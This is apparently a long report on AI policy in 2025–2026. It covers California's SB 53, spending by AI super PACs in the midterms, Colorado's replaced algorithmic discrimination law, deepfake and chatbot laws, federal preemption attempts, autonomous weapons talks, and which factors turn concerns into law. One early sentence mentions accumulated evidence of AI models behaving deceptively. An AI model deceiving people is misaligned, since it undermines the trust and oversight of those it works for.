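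Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. SB 53 also singles out the largest models, yet he signed it, so its lighter burden and the weaker opposition to it probably mattered more.

Other things also changed during the year. An expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto recommended more transparency, which gave him a reason to sign a bill based on that recommendation. Evidence of deceptive behaviour by models had also accumulated. But New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum down to $1 million in the final law.

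SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature comfortably despite lobbying against it, but its opponents persuaded the governor to veto it.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, was meant to make legislators more cautious. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

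The industry also financed the other side. Anthropic has substantially supported Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. The company gave millions of dollars to an associated non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. Pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups favouring safety rules or attacking the industry's power spent $44.4 million. Stan gives a total of $79 million from a different tracker. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million, but this is what AI companies, executives and investors gave to groups on both sides, including some that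 do not disclose their donors.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month, so the defeat evidently did not deter every state from regulating AI.

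After the primaries, the super PACs mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more competitive races that the network entered and lost. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) considers only the South Carolina race competitive.

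Public First's Democratic candidates won, and most of its Republican candidates lost. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that Tomorrow Together, which supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six of its races.

These records are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and all six candidates Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. A super PAC can also improve its win rate by supporting candidates who are already certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

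Evidence about voters is mixed too. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when pollsters let people name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres. Many voters apparently cared about AI without voting mainly on it.

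The results may still affect legislation, because a super PAC's influence depends partly on fear. Politicians who expect an expensive campaign against them may drop a bill before the super PAC spends any money. Hashim argues that members of Congress will now fear Leading the Future less. Its donors may also have had doubts. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says the group reported no new donations in the last full quarter before the election. The group finished with just over $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

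The industry's leaders also had little political goodwill. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reports that members of both parties said they had lost patience with executives who alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom. A costly law meets weaker resistance if politicians do not want to be seen defending the companies that would pay for it.

### Why anyone writes the bill

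Legal fit and weak opposition can explain which bills survive, but not why they are proposed. Idaho's law needed Clayton, and SB 53 needed a senator willing to try again after a veto. A state could require developers to keep the weights of retired models, as Anthropic has already promised to do. The cost would be small, and few companies would have reason to fight it. No state has passed such a law, probably because hardly anyone has asked for one.

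A bill's promoters also affect its cost. Wiener dropped the provisions that developers most disliked, and Chaney removed the bias test. These changes helped weaken the opposition, so it is hard to treat weak opposition as an independent cause. Judging bills only after they pass would also be circular, as with focusing events. A fair test would rate bills for cost and legal fit when legislators introduce them, including those that later fail.

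The DEFIANCE Act would do badly on that test. Congress gave victims of real intimate images a federal right to sue in 2022, and the act would extend that right to deepfakes, so the legal fit is excellent. The burden would fall mainly on people who make or share the images, yet the bill is still stuck in the House.

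## Whether adopted policies last

A bill can still fail after it passes. Legislators can repeal or postpone it, judges can strike it down, companies can ignore it, and a new government can keep an office open but change its work.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several large American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. The 1986 tax reform fared worse. It closed many tax breaks, but industries lobbied for new ones, and the public that had gained from a simpler system did not organise to defend it. After a reform passes, it still needs support from people who would lose something if it were repealed. The reasons a policy was adopted may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will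 last.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's 2024 act required companies that built or used AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination when a system was a substantial factor in an important decision, such as whom to hire. Companies that used the systems also had to run a risk management programme and write impact assessments, which are studies of the harm a system might do.

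Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, expressed reservations when he signed Colorado's AI act. It was due to take effect in February 2026, which gave its opponents almost two years to change it. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, and at a special session that August legislators agreed only to postpone it until the end of June 2026. Polis also backed the proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that wanted to keep the original act.

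Businesses opposed the act mainly over its effect on Colorado's economy. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state Senate, says in CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* that the act discouraged technology companies from coming to the state and drove some away.

In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, claiming it violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department then moved to join the case. Weeks later the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, with votes from both parties. Frizell said the bill arrived very late in the session and "just flew through". Polis signed it on 14 May.

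| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None, though existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments and risk management | Required | Not required |
| Discrimination that a company discovers | Company must report it to the attorney general | No duty to report |
| Notice that a company is using such a system | Required | Required, with less detail |
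| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Ways to challenge it | Correction of wrong personal data, and human review in some cases |
| Banks and credit unions | Largely exempt | Covered |
| Start date | June 2026, after the delay | 1 January 2027 |

EPIC objects that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements, exempts many likely users of the technology, and gives individuals no right to sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

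The law firm Goodwin makes the defenders' fullest case in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, which says the new law is "far from gutting" the old protections. The new law applies wherever software is more than a trivial factor in a decision, probably a lower threshold than before. If a decision is discriminatory, the software's developer and user share liability according to fault, and neither can shift it to the other by contract. Goodwin expects companies to keep testing their systems so they can defend themselves. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the law still covers more than California's comparable rules, which apply only when software substantially replaces a human decision.

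Goodwin is right that the law now covers more organisations, including banks, although it also exempts several uses, such as advertising and fraud prevention. The critics have the better argument on bias. Goodwin's prediction depends on companies fearing discrimination claims, but the new notices tell a rejected applicant only about the decision in her own case, which is rarely enough to reveal bias. She can have false information corrected, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that she has no right to correct a score or prediction. The new law also no longer requires the impact assessments, which could have shown regulators whether a system treated groups differently.

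Polis and the legislature had been trying to change the act for at least a year before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot have started the retreat, though it may have sped it up. The long delay probably did more damage, because it gave businesses time to organise before job applicants had received any benefit from the act that they might fight to keep.

The same argument about timing has begun over the replacement. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, published revised draft rules on 6 October. Technology, banking and other business groups complained of the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to follow them (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser's department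 had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's law on hiring software, which requires an annual bias audit, is still in force but has had little effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the law applies only when software largely replaces or outweighs human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does.

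The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this law because applicants seldom know that software has ranked them.

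### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's duties on high-risk AI systems, including hiring software, were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and many businesses said they could not prepare without them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Digital rights groups called the plan a concession to industry. EU institutions reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026, as Goodwin mentions.

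The act's duties on general-purpose models, including those that address catastrophic risk, began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to delay them. Most of the act's provisions on bias did not start on time.

### The renamed safety institute

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". The centre kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

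Lutnick could make the change by announcement because Congress had never written the institute's purpose into law. Work on fairness lost more than work on security. *Wired* had reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the institute's research partners left out "AI safety" and "AI fairness". In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Both offices have outlasted the governments that founded them, but anyone who had supported them to reduce discrimination would have lost that part of the policy.

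### Deepfake laws in court

California passed a wider ban on deceptive election deepfakes in 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued as soon as Governor Newsom signed it. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. He found that it restricted political speech because of its content, when less restrictive remedies were available, such as correcting the falsehood with more speech. California's newspaper publishers had made much the same argument against the 2019 law. The judge also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove such deepfakes, ruling that federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

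Minnesota's 2026 law on sexual deepfakes bans "nudification" technology, which turns a picture of a real person into a realistic nude. It was the first state law of its kind, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). Companies face penalties of $500,000 per violation.

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts protected speech. The state replies that the law is narrowly tailored to non-consensual sexual images, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) disputes this, although its author has little sympathy for either Musk or the apps.

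On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's anti-nudification law while xAI's lawsuit continues. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes his remark that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an undisputed harm. But he based his ruling mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day. Minnesota can enforce the ban for now, though no court has found it constitutional.

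### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. Republicans first tried to do so with the ten-year ban that Polis supported, which they attached to a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described a second attempt that November, which also failed.

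President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order and reports EPIC director Alan Butler's objection that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

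In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Colorado had already repealed that act (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). By late November neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling. Goodwin judged in its review of the Colorado law that federal pressure had not slowed state lawmaking. Connecticut, for instance, adopted a broad AI law in 2026 after its governor rejected a trade group's request to veto it.

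That group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says companies need one national set of rules. It counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

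The leading House bill is narrower than the ten-year ban. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate the companies that use AI.

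Those three areas make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers, so the July bill threatened laws on existential risk more than laws on deepfakes. The bill might not weaken policy on existential risk overall, because it would set federal requirements in the same areas.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had passed House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the full House. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the override to a "floor", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws, and the Democrats, who will control the House from January, are likely to prefer the floor.

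### Comparing what survived

Three features might make a policy last: it imposes a narrow duty, targets individual wrongdoers, and has support from both parties. Seven laws allow a rough comparison.

| Law | Who must comply | Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law, 2021 | Employers | Narrow | In force, few published audits |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Companies | Broad | Replaced before it took effect |
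| EU high-risk rules, 2024 | Mostly companies | Broad | Agreement to postpone |
| California election deepfake law, 2024 | Mostly individuals | Narrow | Struck down |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Individuals and platforms | Narrow | In force |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Frontier developers | Narrow | In force |
| Minnesota nudification ban, 2026 | Companies | Narrow | In force, under appeal |

Narrow duties have lasted best. Lawmakers retreated from the two broad laws before companies had to comply, while four of the five narrow ones are still in force. But New York's law has probably lasted in part because employers can avoid it so easily that they have little reason to seek its repeal.

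Targeting individual wrongdoers helps a law withstand lobbying but doesn't help it much in court. A court struck down California's election law on free-speech grounds even though it mainly targeted individuals. Laws against sharing intimate images without consent have done better in court, including in the state supreme courts that considered them before 2021.

The evidence is mixed on whether cross-party support helps policies last. Colorado passed its 2024 act mainly with Democratic votes, and the replacement may last longer because Republicans helped write it. But the EU agreed to postpone much of the AI Act even though the European Parliament had approved it by 523 votes to 46, with support from left and right. The near-unanimous vote in Minnesota impressed Judge Frank, but such support cannot make an unconstitutional law valid.

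The time between a law's passage and its start date may matter as much as any of these. Colorado allowed 20 months and the European Union two years, whereas SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. Delay does not always undo a law, since the Take It Down Act gave platforms a year and its removal rule still took effect. The risk seems greatest when well-organised companies expect large costs. Broad laws also tend to need longer preparation, so seven cases are too few to separate the effects of breadth and delay.

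The record is also very short. New York City's law is the oldest in the table, and the city has enforced it only since July 2023. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too little time to tell whether it is durable or has just not been seriously tested. Colorado's replacement law and the frontier laws of New York State and Illinois have not yet taken effect.

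## The explanations compared across more cases

So far, this report has matched each explanation with the case that suits it best. A fairer test is to score every concern on every factor. The scores below describe each concern just before its first well-known binding law: the state laws of 2019 for deepfakes, New York City's 2021 law for algorithmic bias, and California's 2025 law for existential risk. Model welfare has no such law, so its scores are as of December 2026.

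| Factor | Existential risk | Algorithmic bias | Deepfakes | Model welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | No | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Money | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company staff | Yes | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Media attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal fit with weak opposition | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| **Stage reached by December 2026** | Binding law | Enforced | Enforced | Company rule |

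Some of these scores need explaining. Foundations and technology investors set up a $27 million fund for AI ethics in 2017, so algorithmic bias had donors too, though they gave less than the donors for existential risk. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest was public by 2020, but it involved policing rather than hiring, the subject of New York City's law. Deepfakes count as enforced because the Federal Communications Commission used older telephone rules to fine the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million in 2024.

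### What four cases can rule out

A factor is not necessary if a concern became law without it, and not sufficient if a concern had it but did not become law. One case is enough to show either, provided its score is not open to dispute.

Philanthropic money was neither necessary nor sufficient for a concern to become policy. Three states passed laws on deepfakes in 2019, before donors had funded a substantial body of specialists on the subject. Between 2017 and 2022, existential risk received large grants and several institutes worked on it, but no binding law addressed it.

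The money may still have contributed. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the example of a house fire started by a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since a dropped cigarette could have burned the house down, and it was not sufficient, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby. It still caused this fire, because the other conditions present would not have been enough without it. Money may have played the same role in the laws on frontier developers, by funding a proposal that legislators could use once ChatGPT had made them want one.

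Support from company staff was also neither necessary nor sufficient for a law. States passed the early deepfake laws without help from insiders, and model welfare has had committed insiders at Anthropic since 2024 but no law. Staff seem to matter more for company rules, and Anthropic's employees did obtain one, but staff support was neither necessary nor sufficient for those either. Timnit Gebru had a senior post at Google and lost her argument there, while IBM, Microsoft and Amazon changed their facial recognition policies in 2020 mainly under outside pressure.

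Heavy media coverage passes both tests on these four cases, because all three concerns that became law had it and model welfare did not. But the rule that a concern needs either money or an incident fits the four cases equally well.

More careful scoring would not solve this problem. Six factors that can each be present or absent allow 64 combinations, and four concerns provide evidence on at most four of them. Nor can anyone calculate how much each factor matters, because infinitely many sets of six weights would fit four results.

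### Why a study needs failures

Three of the four concerns became law, probably a much higher rate than for AI concerns in general. In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how badly a sample of successes can mislead. Many scholars believed that weak trade unions helped poor countries' economies grow, because South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had all grown quickly while repressing unions. Geddes looked at a much larger set of developing countries and found hardly any relationship. Many governments had repressed unions while their economies stagnated, but scholars had not been studying those cases.

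Coverage could be misleading in the same way if many heavily covered concerns went nowhere. Four more cases help to check, since they differ in coverage, in opposition and in outcome:

| Case | Starting point | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Campaign launched, 2013 | No treaty, talks continue until 2028 |
| Job loss | Widely reported study, 2013 | Disclosure rules in three states |
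| Chatbot harm to children | First major lawsuit, October 2024 | Laws in at least twelve states |
| Data centres | Local protests, early 2020s | Opponents won nearly all of 41 local votes |

### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have had most of the advantages that the six explanations describe. An international coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in April 2013. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film in which swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to kill political opponents. It drew more than two million views on YouTube, and diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva saw it the same month. In a 2018 poll across 26 countries, 61% of adults opposed fully autonomous weapons.

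Insiders helped too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference that November was the next chance to start negotiating binding rules.

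The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block a proposal that 98 states supported or were open to. A group of experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC (2026)), and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the agreement watered down.

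The campaign did better in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and gives no country a veto. There, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But such resolutions do not bind governments.

Existing law also hindered the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Legislators could extend their bans on intimate images to cover deepfakes, but Russia argued that the laws of war already governed autonomous weapons and that no new treaty was needed. A concern's fit with existing law can therefore work against a new rule if opponents persuade people that the existing law is enough.

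A treaty is much harder to get than a state law, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the campaigners. If measures short of a treaty count, at least one government had acted before they began. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The directive is a standing rule, but the department wrote it for itself and can change it.

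### Job loss

In 2013, Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Newspapers repeated the figure for years, and the release of ChatGPT revived interest in the subject in 2022. If press coverage were enough to produce policy, legislators would have acted long before 2025.

Since then they have mostly required disclosure. American employers must generally give workers notice before a mass layoff. In 2025 New York's labour department began asking employers to state on these notices whether AI had contributed. A similar requirement took effect in Connecticut in October 2026, and California's starts in July 2027 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). A federal bill to make companies report AI-related layoffs has sponsors in both parties but has not passed.

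New York's requirement has so far produced no information, because no employer cited AI on a notice in the year after the change. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Yet employers across the country gave AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The national figure does not show how many of those cuts were in New York, but it makes underreporting more likely than a complete absence of such layoffs there.

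California's law is also mild. It leaves the 60-day notice period, the penalties and the size of layoff covered unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* by Littler, a law firm that represents employers. Unions sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Wilson's scheme predicts a compromise when both sides are organised, and adding a disclosure duty to an existing notice is a compromise.

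Workers who lose their jobs are identifiable, but the cause is often unclear. A dismissed employee may suspect that software replaced her but be unable to prove it, much like an applicant rejected by a biased program. The new notices could supply some of the missing evidence if employers filled them in honestly.

### Chatbots and children

Lawmakers acted much faster on chatbots that children form relationships with. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026. These dates come from AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, which traces the whole wave of legislation to Garcia's lawsuit.

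By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed such laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine will take effect in 2027. Most of the laws require a company to tell users that they are talking to a machine, protect minors from certain content, and respond when someone expresses thoughts of suicide. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* gives the example of directing such a user to a crisis line.

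Both Republican and Democratic states passed these laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Idaho and Nebraska alongside Oregon and Washington. New York went further in October 2026 and banned certain "unsafe" chatbot behaviour towards children (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). Education Week reported that New York City also banned generative AI in elementary and middle schools that September, and that Los Angeles suspended its use by all students. These school rules cover far more than companion chatbots.

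Identifiable victims are the obvious explanation for chatbot safety laws, and several families have spoken publicly. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, describes Juliana Montoya, a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at thirteen and died by suicide within a year. But McQue's main finding is that companies have tried to write the safety rules to exempt some of their key products. If they succeeded, the resulting laws passed easily partly because of those exemptions.

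Timing helped too. Unlike the first victims of deepfakes, Garcia came forward after ChatGPT's release, when legislators were already considering AI bills.

### Data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

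The campaign against data centres is the clearest case of a concern that succeeded despite strong opposition. The companies that build them are among the richest in the world and had strong reasons to fight restrictions. But voters decide ballot measures directly, so the industry could not win by persuading a governor or a committee chair. Local governments also already decide what people may build and where, which gave opponents of data centres a familiar legal tool.

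The burdens fell on particular towns, where residents could see the building site and their own electricity bills, so opponents did not need a single disaster or famous victim. Their near-perfect record probably exaggerates their strength, because campaigners tend to put a measure on the ballot where they expect to win.

### Ten concerns from a 2024 list

These four cases were chosen after their outcomes were known, so they could have been picked to suit an argument. A list of concerns written before the outcomes were known is a better test. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published such a list in May 2024. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (Omaar and Castro, 2024) describes 28 concerns and recommends a response to each.

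ITIF is generally sceptical of technology regulation, and large technology companies are among its funders. Omaar and Castro recommended new regulation for only ten of the 28 concerns, and AI-specific regulation for four. They were advising on policy, not predicting it, so their list is useful here mainly as a catalogue of concerns.

The table rates how widely ten of the concerns have been adopted into law. A law counts if Congress or a US state passed it after 20 May 2024, it is binding, and it addresses that particular harm from AI. It still counts if it was later repealed, but local rules, executive orders and pending bills do not count. Adoption is "wide" if Congress or at least ten states have passed such a law, and "narrow" if only one to nine states are known to have done so.

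| Concern | ITIF's advice in 2024 | Adoption by December 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment with fake images | Regulate | Wide | Take It Down Act |
| Election deepfakes | Regulate | Wide | State disclosure rules |
| Unhealthy attachment to AI companions | No new policy | Wide | Companion chatbot laws |
| Help with building bioweapons | Regulate | Narrow | California's SB 53 |
| Harmful automated decisions | Regulate | Narrow | California's limits on automated dismissal |
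| Discrimination | Support, but do not regulate | Narrow | Illinois's 2024 law on AI in employment |
| Workplace surveillance | Support, but do not regulate | Narrow | California's limits on inferring emotions |
| Superintelligence | Support, but do not regulate | Narrow | California's SB 53 |
| Mass unemployment | No new policy | Narrow | California's layoff notices |
| Technology monopolies | No new policy | None known | – |

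"Support" covers measures such as research funding and voluntary standards. For superintelligence, Omaar and Castro proposed an institute to look for signs of advanced machine intelligence.

Each of the three widely adopted concerns has a victim legislators could easily picture: a humiliated schoolgirl, a bereaved parent, or a candidate like themselves. None of the other seven has an equally obvious victim, except perhaps a worker fired by software. This supports a limited form of the incident explanation. Victims seem to help a law spread from a few states to many, but several concerns without well-known victims still became law somewhere.

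The narrow scores also depend heavily on California, which supplies five of the six examples. A concern can therefore look adopted because one legislature is active, even when the rest of the country has ignored it. California's governor signed three of the laws on 30 September 2026. Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the signing as a response to the lack of federal regulation. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), the package went beyond employment and included a law protecting doctors' freedom to use their own judgment when AI tools assist in patient care.

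ITIF's view of chatbots changed with events. In 2024 Omaar and Castro found that research on who used AI companions was too limited to justify any policy. Five months later Garcia sued. By August 2026 states had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, and ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) recommended targeted safeguards and better parental controls while warning against "moral panic".

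The list reduces the problem of selecting successes but does not remove it. Omaar and Castro drew it partly from existing regulatory activity, so many of the concerns were already on official agendas. Model welfare and autonomous weapons are not among the 28. The ten in the table are also among the easier to score, which probably favours concerns that led to laws. The narrow scores are minimums, since little-noticed state laws could be missing.

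### What a thousand documents cover

A much larger collection of documents allows a rough check of these explanations. MIT researchers took about 1,000 AI governance documents from a database maintained by CSET, a Georgetown think tank, and used a language model to rate how well each one covered each risk in a standard classification.

Security flaws, governance failures, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency appeared in the most documents. The least covered risks were AI welfare and rights, dangers from interactions between AI systems, devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. MIT's researchers suggest that coverage may reflect how mature a subject is, whether technical or legal frameworks for it already exist, and how directly it matches established regulatory concepts. The last two possibilities are close to legal fit. Privacy and security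 had laws, regulators and specialists long before ChatGPT.

The mapping agrees with the other evidence on model welfare and on monopolies, which are a form of concentrated power. It agrees less well on environmental harm, since opponents of data centres won nearly everywhere they put the question to voters. This is probably because the documents are mostly American, mostly federal and mostly proposals, so they would rarely include a town's zoning vote. The language model also tended to mark risks as covered when the documents barely addressed them. Coverage measures what officials write about, and many proposals on a subject can be written without any becoming law.

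### Which explanations survive

With the extra cases, every factor fails as a simple rule:

| Factor | A law without it | No law despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | California's SB 53 | DEFIANCE Act |
| Demonstrations | Idaho's ban on AI personhood | Biased online advertising, after Sweeney's 2013 test |
| Money | The 2019 deepfake laws | Existential risk, 2017–2022 |
| Company staff | The 2019 deepfake laws | Model welfare |
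| Media attention | Idaho's ban on AI personhood | Autonomous weapons |
| Legal fit with weak opposition | Colorado's 2021 insurance law | DEFIANCE Act |

Some of the failures are provisional, because the House could still pass the DEFIANCE Act and the weapons talks could still lead to a treaty. Media attention distinguished the successes from the failures in all four original cases, but it does not in the larger set. Autonomous weapons had years of coverage without a treaty, and the press covered job loss for more than a decade before any state required even a disclosure.

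Combinations of factors explain the cases better than any single factor. One possibility is that a concern becomes law when three conditions are met: something makes the harm concrete, a workable proposal is ready, and nobody who could block it alone does so. A victim, a measurement or a rising electricity bill can make the harm concrete. Donors, unions or an older statute can supply the proposal. This explanation fits deepfakes, algorithmic bias, chatbots, data centres and the frontier laws. It also fits the failures, since model welfare lacks a demonstrable harm, and the weapons treaty and the DEFIANCE Act each faced an opponent able and willing to block it. The laws against AI personhood are an exception, because they passed without any concrete harm.

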